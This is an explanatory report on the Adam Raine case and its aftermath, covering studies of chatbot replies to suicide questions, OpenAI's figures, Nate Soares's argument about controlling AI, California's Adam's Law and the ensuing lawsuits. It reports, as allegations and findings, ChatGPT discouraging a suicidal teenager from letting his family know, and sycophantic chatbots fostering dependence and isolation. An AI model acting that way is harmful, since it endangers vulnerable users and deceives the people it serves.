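In March 2026 a RAND team put the same 30 questions to five newer models, asking each question 100 times in the public app and 100 times through the programming interface (API) that other companies use to build products on a model. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models directly answered questions in the most dangerous category in 4.6 per cent of attempts in the apps and 24.8 per cent through the API. In the next most dangerous category, the figures were 48.4 and 80.1 per cent.

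The results don't show steady improvement. The 2025 study, which also reached the models through APIs, recorded no direct answers in the top category. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because the 2026 study added Grok and Llama. ChatGPT made some progress. Its rate of direct answers in the second category fell from 78 per cent to about 61 per cent through the API, and was about 41 per cent in the app. About two-thirds of the direct answers in the two most dangerous categories also included a referral to help.

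Going by these results, the app is generally the safer choice for a single question, although Gemini was slightly more direct in its app overall. But Cantor and colleagues tested only single questions, and Adam's conversations went on for months.

### Why short tests miss long conversations

Peart and her colleagues at Oxford tested what happens when a user reveals distress gradually. Three experienced mental health support workers helped them write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse and decided what a good response to each would be. In every scenario, a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook, over 21 messages. The researchers either put five signs of distress in the last message or scattered them through the conversation. They kept the wording the same, so any difference in the results would come from how the user disclosed the signs.

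Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 responded as the support workers wanted in 26 to 59 per cent of conversations when the signs appeared together, but in only 3 to 6 per cent when they were scattered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better, with 68 to 97 per cent and 59 to 87 per cent. A company that tested its model only with concentrated messages could honestly report good results even if the model missed most of the users who disclose their distress a little at a time.

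This is probably the best evidence we have about the early part of Adam's story, when he was using ChatGPT for schoolwork and began to mention that he felt numb. It applies less well to his last weeks. By March he was telling ChatGPT about suicide attempts, and one of its replies called what he described active suicidal ideation. ChatGPT had identified the danger by then, and the failure was in the conversation that followed.

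A scripted test can hardly measure how a bad reply changes what the user says or does next, because the researchers write the user's messages in advance. The main worry in Adam's case is that the replies did change what he did, for instance by discouraging him from letting his family find out. He also came back every day to a chatbot that had stored details about him, and 21 messages would have been a small part of a day's conversation for him in April.

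Several researchers have therefore proposed judging the whole course of a conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, published in April 2026, describes a minority of users who seem to drift over days or weeks into delusions or a suicidal crisis, but it also accepts that many of the benefits of chatbots are real. Longer tests would still not show whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide overall, which nobody knows yet. Zuromski and colleagues found no research that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect that risk.

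### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal users

Unlike outside researchers, OpenAI has access to a vast number of real conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied that rate to the 900 million users that OpenAI claims and got more than 1.35 million people a week.

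To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, asked clinicians to review them, and used them to identify such conversations in ChatGPT's traffic. The company called this an initial analysis and warned that the numbers might change materially. It also admitted that it had to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. These conversations are so rare that if the system wrongly flagged just one user in a thousand, those mistakes would make up two-thirds of the 0.15 per cent. The system must also miss some people who hide their intentions or only hint at them.

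Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT does harm or good, because it would lump together people who were suicidal before opening the app, people whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a friend, and people whom it made worse. To measure an effect, researchers would have to compare what happened to similar people who did and did not use ChatGPT. The estimate does give a sense of scale. If ChatGPT badly mishandled one in a hundred of those 1.35 million users, that would be 13,500 people every week.

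In the same post, OpenAI reported that clinicians had compared its updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found that GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers. That is a real improvement on the model Adam used, although OpenAI chose and ran the test. The clinicians agreed with one another on what a good answer was only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

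### The case as evidence about controlling AI

Some AI safety researchers saw a wider problem in Adam's death. Two weeks after the Raines sued, Milmo (2025) interviewed Nate Soares for the Guardian article *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of highly advanced AI, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that OpenAI had not intended ChatGPT to behave with a teenager as it did with Adam, and that the case was therefore a small, early example of a failure that would be catastrophic in a superintelligent system.

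Nate Soares's reasoning starts from how companies make AI systems. They train a model on huge amounts of data and reward the behaviour they want, without writing out the rules it will follow. The Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) sums up his view with the phrase "grown not crafted". The company then finds out what it has made by using it, and sometimes discovers unwelcome behaviour it did not expect.

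This account fits OpenAI's admission that its safeguards had not worked as intended better than it fits the Raines' lawsuit. Their lawyers called Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". If OpenAI wanted users to depend on ChatGPT and succeeded, the problem was the company's aims rather than its lack of control. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) similarly argued that a safe chatbot would need less engagement and less sycophancy, which would make it less attractive to users and much less profitable.

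Sycophancy may connect the two explanations. A company can train a model to please users for commercial reasons and unintentionally get one that also agrees with their despair. Peart and colleagues cite research that gives this some support. Cheng and other researchers found that, across 11 widely used models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, people who used a deliberately sycophantic chatbot became nearly as willing to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Neither study was about suicide, but both make Adam's attachment to ChatGPT easier to understand.

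One death supports Soares's general claim by showing that a company can release a product to hundreds of millions of people without knowing how it will behave in an important situation. But it can't show how common such failures are, or whether they get worse as models become more capable. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 suggest that this fault has become less frequent, and the wide gap between the Claude models and the other four in the Oxford tests suggests that developers can reduce it.

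Soares could reply that OpenAI made its repairs after people had been hurt, and that with a superintelligent system there would be no second chance. This is the crux of his argument, and Adam's case has little bearing on it. The case illustrates Soares's starting point well but is weak evidence for his conclusion, because nothing in the published excerpts suggests that ChatGPT was pursuing a goal of its own, and a model that agrees too readily is very different from one that resists its makers.

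### Readers and the wider public

Most people knew the case only through the coverage, and some of them repeated the lawsuit's allegations as fact. School Library Journal's *Teens, AI, and Mental Health* told librarians that ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from seeking help and offered to help write a suicide letter, without attributing either claim to the lawsuit. It also quoted the family's statement that he had "replaced virtually all human friendship and counsel" with an AI companion, which is hard to reconcile with Hill's report that he went to the gym with his brother almost every night. Even in a scientific journal, Zuromski and colleagues listed the case among incidents that had "demonstrated" serious harm. The review *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, however, advised caution about descriptions of dependency that come from journalists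 and relatives.

The librarians and teachers in School Library Journal focused more on what to do next than on blame. Elissa Malespina, a teacher librarian in New Jersey, said that teenagers see AI as a safe place to talk about their feelings and that parents need to know this. Christopher Harris, who runs a school library system in New York State, doubted that the technology existed "to put in enough guardrails" for young people to use AI as therapy.

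Surveys suggest that many teenagers had experiences they could compare with Adam's. In a Common Sense Media survey cited by School Library Journal, 72 per cent had used AI as a companion at least once, but only 12 per cent used it for emotional or mental health support. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a larger survey of 3,466 American adolescents, in which 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure is alarming, though it depends on what each respondent counted as encouragement. The surveys don't show whom young people held responsible for Adam's death.

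Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, argued about blame in a discussion of Hill's article. The site frontpage reproduces their comments. One commenter wrote that the chatbot had no agency and could bear no responsibility, so OpenAI was responsible for everything it did. Another said that a person who had sent the same messages would face legal liability. Among those who disagreed, one compared blaming the model to blaming a database for what someone looks up in it, and another argued that people are responsible for how they act on what they read. One commenter asked whether the researchers who made a free, downloadable model would be to blame if a teenager had used that instead.

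The commenters also disagreed about Soares's kind of argument. One thought Adam's death and a feared AI catastrophe were the same problem, a failure to align AI with human values. Another complained that people found it more fun to argue about the end of civilisation than to worry about the harm AI companies were already doing. This was a single thread on a forum for programmers, so it doesn't show how many people in the wider public agreed with the commenters.

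Many commenters were more certain about liability than Eric Goldman, the specialist Hill had asked. Goldman, who co-directs the High Tech Law Institute at Santa Clara University, told her there were many open questions about whether internet services are liable for contributing to self-harm, and that the law "just doesn't have an answer to those questions yet".

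## How the case was used in debates over chatbots and teenagers

Legislators began using the Raine case long before any court could answer the legal questions Goldman had raised. Only some of the measures that followed refer to Adam. California named a law after him, but some of the bills and product changes that coverage linked to his death had begun earlier or also had other causes.

### The Senate hearing

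On 16 September 2025, three weeks after filing the lawsuit, Matthew Raine testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son died after using Character.AI, testified at the same hearing. Raine told the senators that ChatGPT started as Adam's homework helper, then became his confidant and finally his "suicide coach".

He was using his lawyers' phrase. Edelson PC represented the family at the hearing as well as in court, and says it has advised the office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and state and federal lawmakers on AI safety legislation (Edelson PC, 2026). The lawyers' account of the case therefore reached politicians directly, as well as through the press, two months before OpenAI filed its answer.

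Until Adam's death, most of the debate about teenagers and chatbots had concerned services like the one Garcia's son had used, and legislators could imagine keeping minors off them without much harm to anyone's education. But Adam had used ChatGPT for help with schoolwork. A law limited to apps sold as companions would not have covered it, and extending the law to any chatbot that can hold a friendly conversation might also stop millions of teenagers from using a study aid. California's legislators spent much of the following year on this problem.

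### What OpenAI changed

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post that mentioned recent "heartbreaking" cases but did not name Adam. The company said it would soon introduce parental controls and was exploring ways for teenagers to choose a trusted contact for emergencies. Bloomberg Government also noted the post.

On the day of the Senate hearing, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate whether a user was under 18. Windows Report's *ChatGPT for Teens* described the rules that would apply to users identified as minors, which included blocking graphic sexual content and, in rare emergencies, alerting law enforcement. OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025. BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT* reported that parents could link their account to their child's, restrict some features and receive a notification if there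 were concerns about the teenager's well-being. In December, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, and in January 2026 it began to roll out age prediction.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI combined these measures in a separate version of the chatbot. ChatGPT automatically moves users into it if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported that the teen version also encourages real-world relationships and steers students towards working through a problem instead of simply giving them the answer.

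In *ChatGPT adds parental controls for teens*, Knutsson presented the changes as a response to the Raines' lawsuit and to a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how AI companies protect children. The timing supports his account, and the notifications are similar to the alert that Maria Raine never received. But OpenAI was under pressure from a regulator, Congress and a lawsuit in the same month, so it is hard to say how many of the changes it would have made without the Raines.

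It is also unclear how well the changes work. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that users could easily get round the teen version's safeguards. The state also claimed that the teen version did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). The second criticism is weaker than it sounds, because a teenager may ask about these subjects for a school essay or because they are worried about a friend, and parents might start ignoring the alerts if they received one every time. It matters more whether the system alerts parents when a child is in danger.

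A lawsuit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, raises that question. His father alleges that Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026 and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Tech Justice Law (2026), formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, represents the family and says he had no history of mental health problems. He died in April, about seven months after OpenAI launched parental controls. If the allegations are right, the new measures failed to protect him, although a parental alert could have worked only if his family had linked their accounts.

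### California's first two bills

In October 2025, Newsom had to decide whether to sign two bills about companion chatbots. Lawmakers had introduced both early that year, before Adam died, so his case cannot have inspired them, though the publicity may have helped them pass the legislature.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to maintain protocols for detecting self-harm content. It defines a companion chatbot broadly, as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. This definition is based on what a chatbot can do, regardless of how it is marketed, so it could cover ChatGPT. The law exempts some narrower products, such as customer-service bots.

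Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said he supported the aim but feared that such broad restrictions could amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products. He also argued that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely.

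His reading of the bill was reasonable. Even the newer models in RAND's tests sometimes failed, so few companies could have said their product was incapable of harm. But the bill's supporters could answer that companies shouldn't offer children a product that can't meet this standard. The two sides disagreed more about who should bear the burden until chatbots improved than about how safe they were.

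Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026 they agreed to back a single measure, but they later halted it. The legislature took up the subject again with SB 1119.

### Adam's Law

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote SB 1119 and named it Adam's Law. It passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 along with 12 other bills on children's online safety, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

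Many of the law's duties correspond to something in Adam's story. According to the California State Senate's summary, operators must refer users in crisis to mental health resources, and they must notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or they know that a child has self-harmed. By default, children's accounts will have time limits, no notifications and limits on the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and only a parent can change these settings. Operators can be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful outputs, including excessive flattery and emotionally manipulative replies that encourage reliance on the chatbot and isolation from friends and family. The Raines' lawyers had alleged that GPT-4o did almost all of this.

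The parental-notice rule might have made the most difference to Adam, since he told ChatGPT about his suicide attempts. But it is unclear when an operator counts as "aware". ChatGPT processed those messages, but no one has shown that an employee read them. If the duty to notify parents begins only when an employee knows of the danger, an operator could avoid it by not having staff read conversations. If it also begins when software detects the danger, operators will have to monitor children's conversations much more closely.

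The law also requires operators to assess the risks of a new or substantially modified companion chatbot before they release it, undergo independent audits and send the findings to the state attorney general. It restricts advertising aimed at children in their conversations with chatbots. Families can sue over violations of the rules on crisis referrals, parental notice, default settings and harmful outputs.

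The Raines called the law "a serious and much needed step forward" and thanked its three authors. Their statement described products like ChatGPT as "companionship chatbots". Lecher likewise reported that companies such as OpenAI could face liability for failing to act. In this debate, at least, the distinction between companion and general-purpose chatbots had largely disappeared.

The Senate's release also states that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT". The Senate was repeating the lawyers' description of the case before any court had ruled on it, and did not mention that it was an allegation. Legislators did not need the claim, because a legislature can act on a risk without proving that it caused a particular death.

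OpenAI supported Adam's Law, even though it is named after a boy whose parents are suing the company. OpenAI said the law combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". The law lets teenagers keep using ChatGPT, which AB 1064 might not have done. OpenAI had also launched its teen version three weeks before Newsom signed the bill, and a company that has already built many of the required features loses little if its competitors have to build them too.

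### Objections and replies

In August 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, warned against moral panic over chatbots. The warning has some merit, because little is known about chatbots' overall effect on suicide risk. A law that made teenagers stop confiding in chatbots could do harm if some of them then confided in nobody.

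Padilla replies that California should "prevent another repeat of the social media disaster". He means that legislators waited too long to regulate social media. Evidence about long-term effects takes years to collect, and children will go on using the products in the meantime. This argument is strongest for duties that would be sensible even if chatbots turned out to help most teenagers, such as crisis referrals and independent audits. It's weaker for time limits, which apply equally to a child who is becoming dependent on a chatbot and one who is revising for an exam.

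Critics also object to age checks on privacy grounds, since a company can't identify children without learning something about its adult users. OpenAI said it might ask some adults for identification if its system could not tell their age, and called this a privacy compromise worth making.

Adam's Law takes a less intrusive approach. It relies on AB 1043, a 2025 law by Wicks under which a device's operating system or an app store sends an app the user's age range. The Senate's release calls this signal "privacy protective", which is fair compared with uploading an identity document. But the signal depends on the age somebody entered during setup, and a teenager who set up his own phone might have entered a false one.

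The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto AB 1709, which restricts social media for users under 16, calling it "well-intentioned, but deeply flawed". Adam's Law, the chatbot measure, was a separate bill in the same package, and Lecher found that it had broader support.

Complaints also came from the other direction, with reports that companies had sought exemptions from chatbot rules. Wicks acknowledged months of negotiation with stakeholders over Adam's Law but said its authors had "held the line on the essential safeguards". The summary partly supports her, because families kept a right to sue, which companies often resist. But it doesn't show what the authors gave up.

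A teenager who knows that the chatbot may contact his parents may tell it less, especially if he is afraid of them. The law's supporters rarely discussed this drawback of parental notice. Adam's case is still a good argument for the rule, since he wrote that he wanted someone in his family to find out.

### The lawsuits that followed

Fortune (2025) reported that the seven suits filed in November 2025, including Allan Brooks's, were on behalf of six adults and one teenager, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for wrongful death (Fortune, 2025), alleging that ChatGPT had intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself.

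The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists the ages of the five people whose deaths were at issue in the first eight suits, which include the Raines'. Adam Raine was 16 and Lacey was 17. The other three were 23, 26 and 48, so a law that protects only minors would not have covered them.

In April 2026, families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in federal court. They claim that OpenAI was negligent because it did not report the shooter to the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). According to Edelson PC, which represents both these families and the Raines, eight months before the attack a safety team recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled it. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologised publicly.

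The Raines had asked, about Adam's flagged messages, what a company must do once its systems detect danger. The Tumbler Ridge suits extend that question and make the privacy problem harder, because a duty to warn would give companies a reason to read more conversations.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. The suits also accuse it of using sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The eight states share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages, so the suits shouldn't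 be counted as eight independent judgements about ChatGPT.

By the time Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November, the Raine case was one of many. The suit brought the number of states suing the company to at least ten. *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026) put Oregon's claim at $2.035 billion. Rayfield told OPB that the suit arose from incidents across the country and that no particular incident in Oregon had led to it.

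The states may also have an easier case to prove than the Raines do, because a state generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death to show that OpenAI misled parents about safety.

### Where the Raine case stands

In November 2025 the lawyers for the seven newer plaintiffs asked to have their cases coordinated with the Raines'. In California, coordination puts related suits from different counties before one judge, who can manage the evidence and common legal questions. The lawyers argued that all the cases involved the same product and that OpenAI would probably raise the same defences. One of the lawyers, Meetali Jain, had also helped file the Raines' suit.

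OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and the bank representing Adams's estate opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists twelve cases, including *Raine*, in the new proceeding, JCCP 5431. It also paused them all until a judge could take over, though the parties still had to discuss outstanding requests for evidence. The order does not give the Raines' reasons for opposing the request, but they had sued more than two months before the other families, and their case now had to proceed at the same pace as the others.

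In July, lawyers told Judge Ethan Schulman that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, and Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that the litigation could last for years. In August, Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs and warned the lawyers to work together "without undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the number of coordinated suits had grown to 33 by 1 December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, described the families as still waiting for the courts to decide whether OpenAI was legally responsible.

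A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, the Raines would have to show that a defect in ChatGPT caused harm, but not that OpenAI had been careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which these rules would not apply.

National Law Review contrasts two earlier rulings on social media. A California court found Facebook more like a service, while a federal court declined to classify whole platforms and asked whether each disputed function was a product. The federal approach would suit the Raines better, because their complaint attacks particular features, such as ChatGPT's memory and its tendency to flatter.

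Garcia's case will not resolve the matter because the parties settled before the court decided whether her defective design claims were right, as Mondaq explained in January 2026. At that point the court in the Raine case had not ruled on whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the Raines could still pursue their negligence claim, but they would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Whether they rely on negligence or product liability, they would have to prove that OpenAI's failure contributed to Adam's death.
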